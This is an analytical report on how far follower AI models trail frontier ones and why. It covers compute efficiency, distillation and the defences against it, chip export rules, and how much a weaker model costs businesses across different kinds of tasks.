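If the best model can do a task that takes a person eight hours, a model six months behind can manage about four and a half hours at the slowest of these rates and just under two at the fastest. Uncertainty about the pace matters as much as uncertainty about the lag, because a four-month lag at the fast rate shortens the tasks a model can do by more than a nine-month lag at the slow one.

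METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and the best models had reached that point by the spring of 2026, so this evidence cannot show whether the 89-day pace continued. In March METR also corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20 per cent. The trends are also based on models succeeding half the time, which is a low standard for most paid work.

Cyber tests provide a rough comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model eighteen months earlier. If growth was steady, the number of steps rose by a factor of about 1.8 every six months, the same as the slow rate above. But the count can't keep growing once models complete the whole attack, so the figure is of little use for judging later models.

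The same lag in months can matter more at some times than at others. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the alarm it caused in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely too strong. But if frontier models can't yet do a job, a model slightly behind them can't either, and once frontier models far exceed what the job requires, a model six months behind may do it perfectly well.

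## Judging whether the gap will widen or close

A measured lag describes the past. The forward-looking gap, scaling01's term for how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier, depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up research. The forces behind this gap are fairly well known, and some can be roughly quantified.

### Cheaper training helps leaders too

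Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year, because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. The cost of training a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. People often take such figures as proof that followers must catch up.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why falling costs don't necessarily close the gap. The same improvement in efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the leaders advance too.

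In this invented example, a leader spends $1 billion a year on training, a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency triples every year. The last two columns show how much the training each budget buys would have cost in year 0.

| Year | Cost of the year-0 frontier level | Leader's training, at year-0 cost | Follower's training, at year-0 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
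| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | $300 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

The follower reaches the year-0 frontier after about 2.1 years. By then the leader is ten times further on, just as it was at the start. If both sides improve at the same rate, the lag is

lag in years = ln R / ln g

where R is the ratio between the two sides' effective computing power (the amount of computing, adjusted for efficiency) and g is the factor by which each side's effective computing power grows in a year. If both also triple their budgets every year, g rises from 3 to 9 and the lag falls to just over one year, though the leader is still ten times ahead. If only the leader triples its budget, the lag grows by six months every year. Pilz and colleagues regard something like that last case as realistic, because the biggest investors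 have raised their spending much faster than everyone else.

A follower catches up when the leader can't improve any further. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has brought almost no improvement since. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) expects something similar across the field, with models trained on modest budgets approaching the best ones because each extra dollar of training compute buys less improvement. This is a serious argument, but it depends on whether performance or capabilities are converging. Pilz and colleagues use performance to mean measures such as a model's error rate in predicting text, and capabilities to mean the problems it can solve. Two models can have nearly equal error rates while only one can finish a long job.

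Efficiency gains also probably don't help all developers equally. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) separates innovations that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. The second kind gives the most benefit to developers that spend the most on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in this group, with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale.

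Followers, however, may gain efficiency faster than leaders, because reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the cost of reaching a capability level that has already been achieved may fall as much as sixtyfold a year. A critic who replied to the post called that an overestimate, but also thought the more usual figure of threefold was too low. If catch-up progress is much faster than progress at the frontier, probably in large part because of copying, the simple model above overestimates the lag.

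### What followers can copy

Knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to do. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several laboratories had their own versions within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives both examples but argues that copying ideas is unlikely to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a developer that immediately understood a new method would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working during that time. Leaders can also learn from followers' papers, while publishing less about their own models than they used to. OpenAI described the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about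 GPT-4 in 2023.

Distillation helps followers much more than leaders. DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model give some idea of how much ability distillation can transfer. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored 94.3 per cent on MATH and 62.1 per cent on GPQA. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9 per cent on MATH but 33.8 per cent on GPQA. So a small model can copy a narrow skill rather well, but it copies broad knowledge badly.

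Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The model outputs used for distillation are cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. These would cost at most $2.5 million at $25 per million tokens, the list price for Claude Opus 4.6 output.

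According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and researchers estimate that this alone should put China 13 months behind. The measured lag is half that. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. These figures fit the formula above almost perfectly, since dividing 16 by 4 leaves a fourfold gap, and ln 4 is half of ln 16. They may fit suspiciously well, because if the researchers attributed to distillation everything that compute couldn't explain, their estimate also includes the effect of the Chinese laboratories' own ideas.

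Several people think those ideas matter more than distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that a stronger model's outputs are a good start for teaching a model to reason, but strongly disagrees that Chinese progress would slow substantially without them. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that distillation improves models only to a limited extent, and pointed to the Chinese laboratories' published research. A follower also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

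There is little doubt that Chinese developers distill American models. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones. It is harder to say how much of China's progress depends on distillation, and the best evidence may come from attempts to stop it.

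### Making models harder to copy

Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. It and OpenAI now try to detect and block accounts used for distillation. Developers also hide their models' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, because a model trained on another model's outputs learns more from the reasoning than from the answers alone. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with this.

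The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from late November, suggests that defences against distillation work. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly three trillion parameters, that month. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards, and another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. This counts against Beren's view, but the sources are anonymous, and trouble obtaining chips could cause the same delays.

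As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to query, Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's. A follower can copy whichever strong model is least protected, so a developer that guards its own model mainly protects its own lead. Unless nearly all developers of strong models do the same, these defences will have only a modest effect on the general gap.

Restricted release is the strictest defence, since a follower can't train on the answers of a model it can't query. While only Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview, a Chinese developer had no lawful way of learning from it. Anthropic restricted access to protect computer systems, but the restriction also slows fast followers. Francis (2026), writing in *Palladium*, would go further and withhold the best models from commercial sale, with the American government helping to pay for them. That would widen the gap for every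 other customer as well as for Chinese developers.

Open-weight releases help narrow the gap, because other developers can build on them without paying for the original training. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how American developers forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, while a Western company may legally learn from a Chinese open model, as the makers of the American model Inkling could from Kimi. Capability that allegedly left the United States through distillation thus returns to smaller American laboratories through China. If distillation becomes harder, those laboratories will lose some of that capability too.

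### Chips and the rental rule

The ratio R in the formula depends mostly on chips. China makes far fewer than it needs, because the United States and the Netherlands stop it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines and it can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips require. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will provide about two-thirds of China's supply by the end of 2027. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin and, by Tom's Hardware's figures, a small fraction of its speed.

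Anthropic says that a lack of compute holds Chinese laboratories back, and that they have stayed close through distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and benefits from the controls, so there is reason for some caution about its claims. But Epoch AI reaches a similar view from its own data. It guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, which would explain why the capability gap hasn't changed much either.

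Chinese companies have bought some American chips legally and smuggled others, but they mostly rent them abroad. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding training data, because they had rented about 300 servers there and sending the data over the internet might have taken months. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), the American outlet The Information found that Nvidia chips overseas were decisive for Kimi K3.

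The US Commerce Department moved against such rentals on 19 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between sites. It also covers intermediaries that train models for restricted companies. Suppliers now need a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too, unless the recipient is American.

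DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released at the end of 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time to train on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That would take about five months with 750 such chips, so a laboratory could still train a model of that size below the threshold if it got everything right the first time. It could hardly train a current flagship model, or run the experiments that use most of a developer's compute.

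Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent overseas. It has released major models every six months, but a source told Reuters that the company expects the interval to reach twelve months or more if it loses overseas access entirely. Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027. The delay matters even if each model is as good as planned, because the best open model would go a year without a replacement. Moonshot has reportedly already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

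The controls may not keep tightening. Ten months before the rental rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened restrictions on sales to China, replacing a presumption that the bureau would refuse licences with case-by-case review. Operators that already rent chips to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. Scarcity also encourages developers to make more efficient models. Z.ai claims that its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but was much less certain about the period after that, when China may make more of its own chips. The November rental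 rule strengthens the short-term forecast, but also gives China another reason to expand its own chip production.

### AI that speeds up its developers' research

All of this assumes that leaders and followers do research at similar speeds, which may soon stop being true. A developer whose best model can write code and run experiments can use it months before anyone else, and on more chips. Leicht told Reed (2026) that coding agents already make up much of the talent in frontier laboratories, and that a new project without them would fall further behind as the leaders kept using their best internal versions.

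Even a small difference in speed would add up. In the example above, if the leader's efficiency grew fourfold a year while the follower's still tripled, the tenfold gap would become nearly eighteenfold in two years. Francis expects a much larger effect, in which models train better models and the first country to reach that point gains a permanent advantage, but he offers no measurements in support. In April Epoch AI judged the existing gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected that to change within a few years.

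A follower can also gain from automated research by using slightly older agents, or by renting the leaders' agents if they allow it. Most ideas need testing on a lot of chips, so research agents without compute achieve less than one might hope. This limits how fast the leaders can pull away, but it still favours them because they own most of the chips. If automated research becomes the main source of progress, past lags will be a poor guide to future ones.

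### Can fast followers pay their way?

A follower has to keep finding money as well as chips. Leicht thinks costs at the frontier keep rising while customers pay for the newest models. He told Reed that a group of middle powers would need something like $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model, that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion, and that nobody can say who would buy the result. A follower content to stay behind wouldn't have to pay that in full, but the revenue figures support him. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours reports, and models with free weights are hard to make money from.

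The reply is that followers can hurt the leaders' business even if their own is poor. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* compares MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. Open weights limit what the leaders can charge, because many customers would switch to a weaker model if the leaders raised their prices much. Francis adds that research and training can take more than half of a major laboratory's compute spending, and a company that sells access to somebody else's open model pays for none of it. In a longer version of his interview, published by 80,000 Hours, Leicht also warns that a follower four months behind would leave the American companies only four months to sell each model before an open one undercut it.

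These arguments are compatible, because open weights hold down prices where customers accept a weaker model, and the leaders earn their money from customers who don't. Open weights also limit what the follower can charge, since any hosting company can sell its open model without paying it anything. If followers ruined the leaders, the followers would have much less to copy. But the leaders would probably restrict access first to protect themselves, which would widen the gap. A follower can stay in business if a government or a profitable parent company funds it, or if it keeps its best model closed.

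The releases of 2026 mostly contradict the claim, based on that last possibility, that Chinese developers are abandoning open release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 in April and Kimi K3 in July, and in November Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight ranking. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Developers are under pressure to close their models because training costs more and free weights bring in little, but so far Alibaba is the only major Chinese developer that has clearly given in. It sells its large Qwen 4 only as a hosted service, though it still offers smaller Qwen models openly. Developers also change their minds in both directions. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success, while Meta, once the most vocal American advocate of open weights, has backed away from them.

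### Signs to watch, and what a pause would do

The release dates of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be the earliest good test. If both appear by the spring of 2027 and do well on tests with secret questions, the chip rule and the defences against distillation have had less effect than Reuters' sources feared. If K4 slips to mid-2027, its developer's forecast was about right. The number of rental licences that Washington grants after February will show how strictly it intends to apply the rule. It will also matter whether Google and Meta make their models harder to distil, whether a Chinese laboratory trains a competitive flagship entirely on Chinese chips, and whether Moonshot keeps publishing its best weights. To judge the effect of research automation, it would help to know how long the leaders use a model themselves before they sell it.

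Pauses make a lag harder to interpret. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leaders stop training for three months. The difference in capability begins to shrink at once, but the measured lag stays at six months until the follower reaches the level at which the leaders stopped. That takes six months, and the lag then drops to three. Someone who watched only the lag would not notice the pause until three months after it had ended.

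Delaying a model's release doesn't delay the developer's own access to it, as delaying training would. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, the public frontier stayed where it was, which gave followers more time to reach it, but OpenAI could still use Astra. Followers may even fall further behind the best unreleased models during such a delay, because they can't query them.

American opponents of a pause argue that China would overtake the United States. 80,000 Hours answers that China keeps up largely with the help of American chips and models, so as it caught up with a paused leader, it would run short of things to copy and have to slow down. That is plausible for a short pause that every leading developer joins. In a long pause, a follower with good researchers could still overtake the leader by discovering something new, which Epoch AI doesn't rule out. If only one company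 paused, Moonshot could keep learning from the others.

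## Telling which tasks need the best model

A firm whose model is six months behind its rival's may lose a great deal or nothing, depending on what it uses the model for. For most tasks, the loss depends on the answers to four questions: whether a better result would be worth anything, whether one mistake spoils the whole job, whether success depends on beating someone else's model, and whether something other than the model holds the work up. The answers usually differ between parts of a large job, so it is better to assess each part separately.

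### Threshold tasks

A job is a threshold task if nobody would pay for a result better than the required standard. Its value rises with the model's ability until the model meets that standard, then levels off. CAISI's ability scores give a rough idea of how much a better model still adds beyond that point. GPT-5.5 is far ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that V4 Pro completes only half the time, but on a task 600 points easier, CAISI's formula gives V4 Pro a success rate of about 96.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 99.7 per cent.

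Whether those last three points are worth paying for depends on how much a failure costs. At November's list prices, the example programming job costs $27 more on Claude Fable 5.2 than on Kimi K3.1 Pro. At those success rates, the better model is worth the extra money only if a failed job costs the firm more than about $800. A failed routine translation or summary rarely costs that much, particularly if someone reads the result before using it.

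A firm can test whether a task needs the best model by giving the same jobs to both models and asking staff whether they would use each result, without telling them which model produced it. Detecting a difference of three percentage points takes a few hundred jobs. A difference that takes a trial that large to notice probably doesn't matter much, unless failures are very expensive or the job has many steps.

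### Long chains of steps

If a model passes each step of a job with probability p, it completes n steps in a row with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, a model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step finishes 61 per cent of jobs, and one that is 98 per cent reliable finishes 36 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a job can be if the model is to finish it with probability s:

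steps = ln s / ln p

If a single error fails the whole job and errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps. At 98 per cent, the figure is 34 steps. When reliability is already high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can complete with the same chance of success.

Economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes this pattern. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, if a product has value only when every step goes well, a worker who makes slightly fewer mistakes is worth far more. But in Gans and Goldfarb's model in *O-Ring Automation*, workers who hand over a task spend the time they save on the tasks they keep, so a machine that does its task slightly worse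 than they did can still improve the finished product.

Sinha and colleagues also tested language models on a task with many steps. They gave each model a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns it was more likely than not to have made a mistake. Its accuracy at each step fell as it went on, partly because models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

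In another version, the models had to add up many numbers in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made one in nearly 10,000 steps and Claude one in about 1,900, so both would have got full marks on a test of single additions. Both models are more than a year old. A short program could do these sums without error, so an easy way to help a weaker model with long jobs may be to let it use ordinary software for every step that software can do.

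The p^n formula assumes that a single error ends the job. If a model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). If the two models above each repair nine errors in ten, they finish 95 and 90 per cent of 50-step jobs, instead of 61 and 36. If the weaker model repairs only half its errors, it finishes 61 per cent. Buyers should therefore test how well a model recovers from mistakes, which benchmarks of short questions hardly measure. Recovery also depends on the mistake being reversible, which is true of a faulty function but not of a payment.

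If someone checks the work every ten steps and has the model redo any faulty stretch, both models finish every job. The 99 per cent model does about 11 per cent more work than in a flawless run, and the 98 per cent model about 22 per cent more. The weaker model therefore does about a tenth more work than the stronger one. Its lower price may well offset that, though the checks also cost money. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) finds that the steps people give to AI tend to come in unbroken chains. A more reliable model is most valuable in these chains because it can do longer stretches between checks.

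### Contests

In a contest, the rival's ability counts as much as one's own. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, attributes the usual formula to Gordon Tullock, who used it for people competing for political favours:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the two sides' capabilities, p is the chance that the side with capability a wins, and m sets how strongly a difference in capability affects that chance. In Tullock's version, a and b are the resources each side commits.

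| Edge in capability | Chance of winning at m = 1 | At m = 3 | At m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 54% | 62% |
| 20% | 55% | 63% | 86% |
| 100% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, interpret m as a measure of noise. When m is close to zero, the result is nearly random, and as m grows, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty. There seems to be no published estimate of m for contests between AI models, but a firm with good records can estimate its own with m = ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln(a / b). For a firm that was 20 per cent better than a rival and won 70 per cent of the contracts they both bid for, m would be about 4.6.

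This formula needs a measure of capability on which "20 per cent better" means something, such as flaws found per week or jobs finished per day. Most AI indices don't qualify, because their zero point is arbitrary. Hirshleifer's alternative suits them better, because it uses the difference between the two sides:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − b)))

Here k plays the part of m. Arena's ratings work this way.

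In both formulas, p can be a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it. A firm with 45 per cent of a market stays in business, but one with a 45 per cent chance at its only contract may not. A small edge also matters more when a contest has many rounds and only the overall winner gets the prize. A side that wins each round 55 per cent of the time will win most of 100 rounds about four times in five, and most of 1,000 rounds almost always.

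Other advantages, such as better data or loyal customers, can make up for a weaker model if m is low. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the formula that multiplies each side's term by a factor for such advantages. If a rival's model is 20 per cent better, the weaker side needs a factor 20 per cent larger than the rival's to draw level at m = 1, and more than six times as large at m = 10. Sometimes the weaker side should stay out. In one of Hirshleifer's examples using the difference formula, the side that values the prize less does best by spending nothing and keeping the 7 per cent it gets anyway.

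Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that cyber attack and defence, financial trading and large-scale services may all be contests in which a competitor needs AI at least as good as its rival's. In *Import Imperatives* he adds that AI will shrink the margins on which firms compete, and cites high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to save microseconds. That example shows how large m can get, but it concerns speed, and a language model that takes seconds to answer is too slow for such trading. Leicht doesn't measure any of this, and he concedes that some uses may not need the best model. Large-scale services look like the weakest of his cases, because customers care about price as well as quality, and a second-best model often costs less.

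### Bottlenecks elsewhere

A better model saves little time when most of a project depends on something other than the model. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and a model can do 30 hours of that work. A second-best model that works five times as fast as a person cuts those 30 hours to 6, and a frontier model that works ten times as fast cuts them to 3. The project takes 76 hours with the second-best model and 73 with the frontier model, so doubling the model's speed saves about 4 per cent.

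Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out a similar limit for the whole economy. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit the total. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with σ at one half, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, which is their rough figure for cognitive work, would raise it by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3.

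A firm can also use the formula to calculate the most an upgrade could be worth. If the tasks it has given to a second-best model account for 5 per cent of its costs, and σ is one half, then a better model doing those same tasks, however good it is, can raise the firm's output by at most about 5 per cent.

A better model can escape that ceiling by taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no further tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth. The estimate is shaky because they call their paper preliminary and asked ChatGPT how much work machines had taken over each year. It also falls to 57 per cent if σ is 0.1. But the reasoning is sound, and it suggests that the best model is worth most on tasks the second-best one can't do at all, especially if those tasks were the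 bottleneck.

People disagree about how long such bottlenecks will last. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent a year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI executives' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward while delaying its benefits. Attackers may gain from a better model much sooner than producers, because they only have to break one link, while a producer has to improve nearly all of them.

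### Repeated attempts with a weaker model

Someone with a weaker model can let it attempt a task more times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Seven attempts at 10 per cent each give a 52 per cent chance of at least one success, but extra attempts don't help if the model has no chance of succeeding on any of them.

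Several attempts with a cheaper model can be better value than one attempt with a more expensive model. At list prices, four attempts with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost as much as one with Fable 5.2. If Kimi solved a fifth of some set of problems on the first try, and its attempts were independent, four attempts would solve 59 per cent, more than a single attempt by a model that solves half.

Repeated attempts at problems are rarely independent, mostly because some problems are much harder than others. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed published answers from older open models, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern probably still holds. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, solved competition mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 per cent of them. Based on the measured success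 rates, the expected share is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Switching between models helps less than one might hope. Mixing in answers from Google's Gemma-7B gained only 1.6 percentage points, because the two models mostly fail on the same problems. If they had failed independently, the gain would have been 5 points. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects, Iyengar also found 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. Some of these problems may have faulty tests, but shared weaknesses probably explain many of the failures.

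More attempts also make a right answer more likely to appear but no easier to recognise, as *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. Llama's attempts eventually included a right answer for 98 per cent of the mathematics problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43 per cent. Similarly, in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of hard problems with a right answer among the attempts from 60 to 69 per cent, but the share for which the system chose a right answer stayed at 38 per cent.

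Iyengar derives the limit that an imperfect checker imposes. Suppose it accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. However many attempts the model makes, the chance of success can't exceed

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If a model is right 10 per cent of the time, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and 1 per cent of its wrong ones, the ceiling on accuracy is 91 per cent, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers instead, the ceiling drops to 51 per cent. In Iyengar's data, language models that judged mathematics answers accepted 93 per cent of the right ones and 51 per cent of the wrong ones. For the same model, those rates would give a ceiling of 17 per cent.

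Adding judges doesn't reliably solve this, since a third of the wrong mathematics answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Using nine judgements per answer instead of one made almost no difference in mathematics, though it improved results on hard science questions by as much as 4.8 points. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combines many unreliable checkers into one score. Iyengar found that this score beat ordinary judges in mathematics but did worse than a single judgement on the science questions.

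Repeated attempts are therefore a good substitute for ability mainly where a computer can check results quickly and strictly, as with formal proofs or programs with thorough tests. Weaker models' mistakes can also be easier to catch. Iyengar found that a standard set of programming tests let through 31 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong programs, but only 1.5 per cent of those by Vicuna-7B, a far weaker model.

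Specialised training can raise a success rate from zero, which repeated attempts can't. It doesn't necessarily bring a model level with the frontier, as GLM-5.3's lag on cyber tests shows. Training can also make repeated attempts less useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases in which further training makes a model better at the first attempt but reduces the share of problems it can solve in 256 attempts. A firm that relies on many attempts should test a specialised model over the same number of attempts before switching to it.

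In a contest, the rival can also make repeated attempts. If one model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts and the other in 20, their chances of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts are 52 and 79 per cent. Failed attempts can also do harm, for instance by alerting a defender or annoying a customer.

### Where common tasks fall

| Task | Closest case | Need for the best model | Basis |
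|---|---|---|---|
| Translating routine documents | Threshold | Low | Judgement |
| Routine coding with good tests | Threshold, with cheap retries | Low | Judgement, supported by reports of use |
| Long coding jobs without supervision | Chain | High, but lower if people check often | Judgement, supported by tests on long tasks |
| Trading against firms that use AI | Contest | High where the model's analysis decides the trade | Judgement |
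| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Contest, often with a long chain | High against hard targets | Measured for exploiting known flaws, judgement for finding new ones |
| Laboratory research | Bottleneck in experiments | Moderate | Judgement |
| Original mathematics | Success rate near zero for weaker models | High | Judgement |

The measured entry is based on the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. Original research is the hardest to classify. A better model can't make cells grow faster, but it may choose better experiments. If several groups are racing to publish the same result, their work is also a contest.

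The same kind of work can fall under different cases for different customers. Translating a product manual is usually a threshold task, but translating a long contract is closer to a chain, because one wrong clause can spoil the whole document. Thresholds can also rise. If most software firms start fixing bugs within an hour because their models make it possible, customers may stop accepting a one-day wait from other firms, and the work becomes more like a contest.

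## Estimating the economic cost of weaker models

Few researchers have given people different models and watched them work, so we know less about how much users lose by working with a second-best model than about how it scores on benchmarks. Existing experiments suggest that professionals work a few per cent more slowly with a model that is six months out of date. Firms that compete directly with users of better models may lose more, but that is harder to measure.

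### Professionals with older models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each used one of thirteen language models, or none, for tasks typical of their profession, such as interpreting a statistical test or evaluating a supplier's contract. A task took about 26 minutes. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work that experts graded at least 5 out of 7.

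Having a model at all mattered much more than which model it was. Workers with AI earned 81 per cent more basic pay per minute than workers without it. Tasks took 8 per cent less time with a model that was a year newer. At that rate, someone whose model is six months older needs about 4 per cent longer, or one extra minute per task.

That estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of about 0.04 implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 15 per cent a year. When relating speed to a model's release date, Merali also assigns the workers without AI to November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's launch. If the regression includes those workers, part of the 8 per cent comes from having any model rather than a newer one. But the experiment may also understate the value of newer models, because participants had only a chat window, while today's agents carry out many steps in other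 software themselves. On tasks that required several such steps, newer models saved participants so little time that the saving could be due to chance.

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), tested 300 professional translators on 1,800 short tasks, also with thirteen models. A tenfold increase in training compute cut translation time by 12.3 per cent and raised earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models in the later experiment, so half a year's growth would save about 5 per cent of a translator's time. This is close to the other estimate, although it leaves out the benefits of better algorithms.

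Translators who took longer than the median on a first task without AI saved 21.1 per cent of their time per tenfold increase in compute, against 4.9 per cent for the faster half. Merali calls the two groups low-skilled and high-skilled, but some translators may be slow because they are careful. If the pattern holds in other professions, teams that already work quickly would lose the least from using an older model.

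The two experiments had different results for quality. Translators' grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7 with each tenfold increase in model compute. In the later experiment, people's grades on analysis and writing averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. Yet when experts graded the models' unedited answers, the grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase, and the best models scored above 6. People who had those models made the answers worse and lost money as a result, because a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

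A firm whose staff behave like this loses no quality by using a second-best model. If it used the models' answers unchanged, a six-month lag would lower quality by about 0.2 points, much less than the 1.6 points or more by which its staff lower the quality of a top model's answer. However, the tasks were short and needed no knowledge of a particular company, which probably favours an unaided model.

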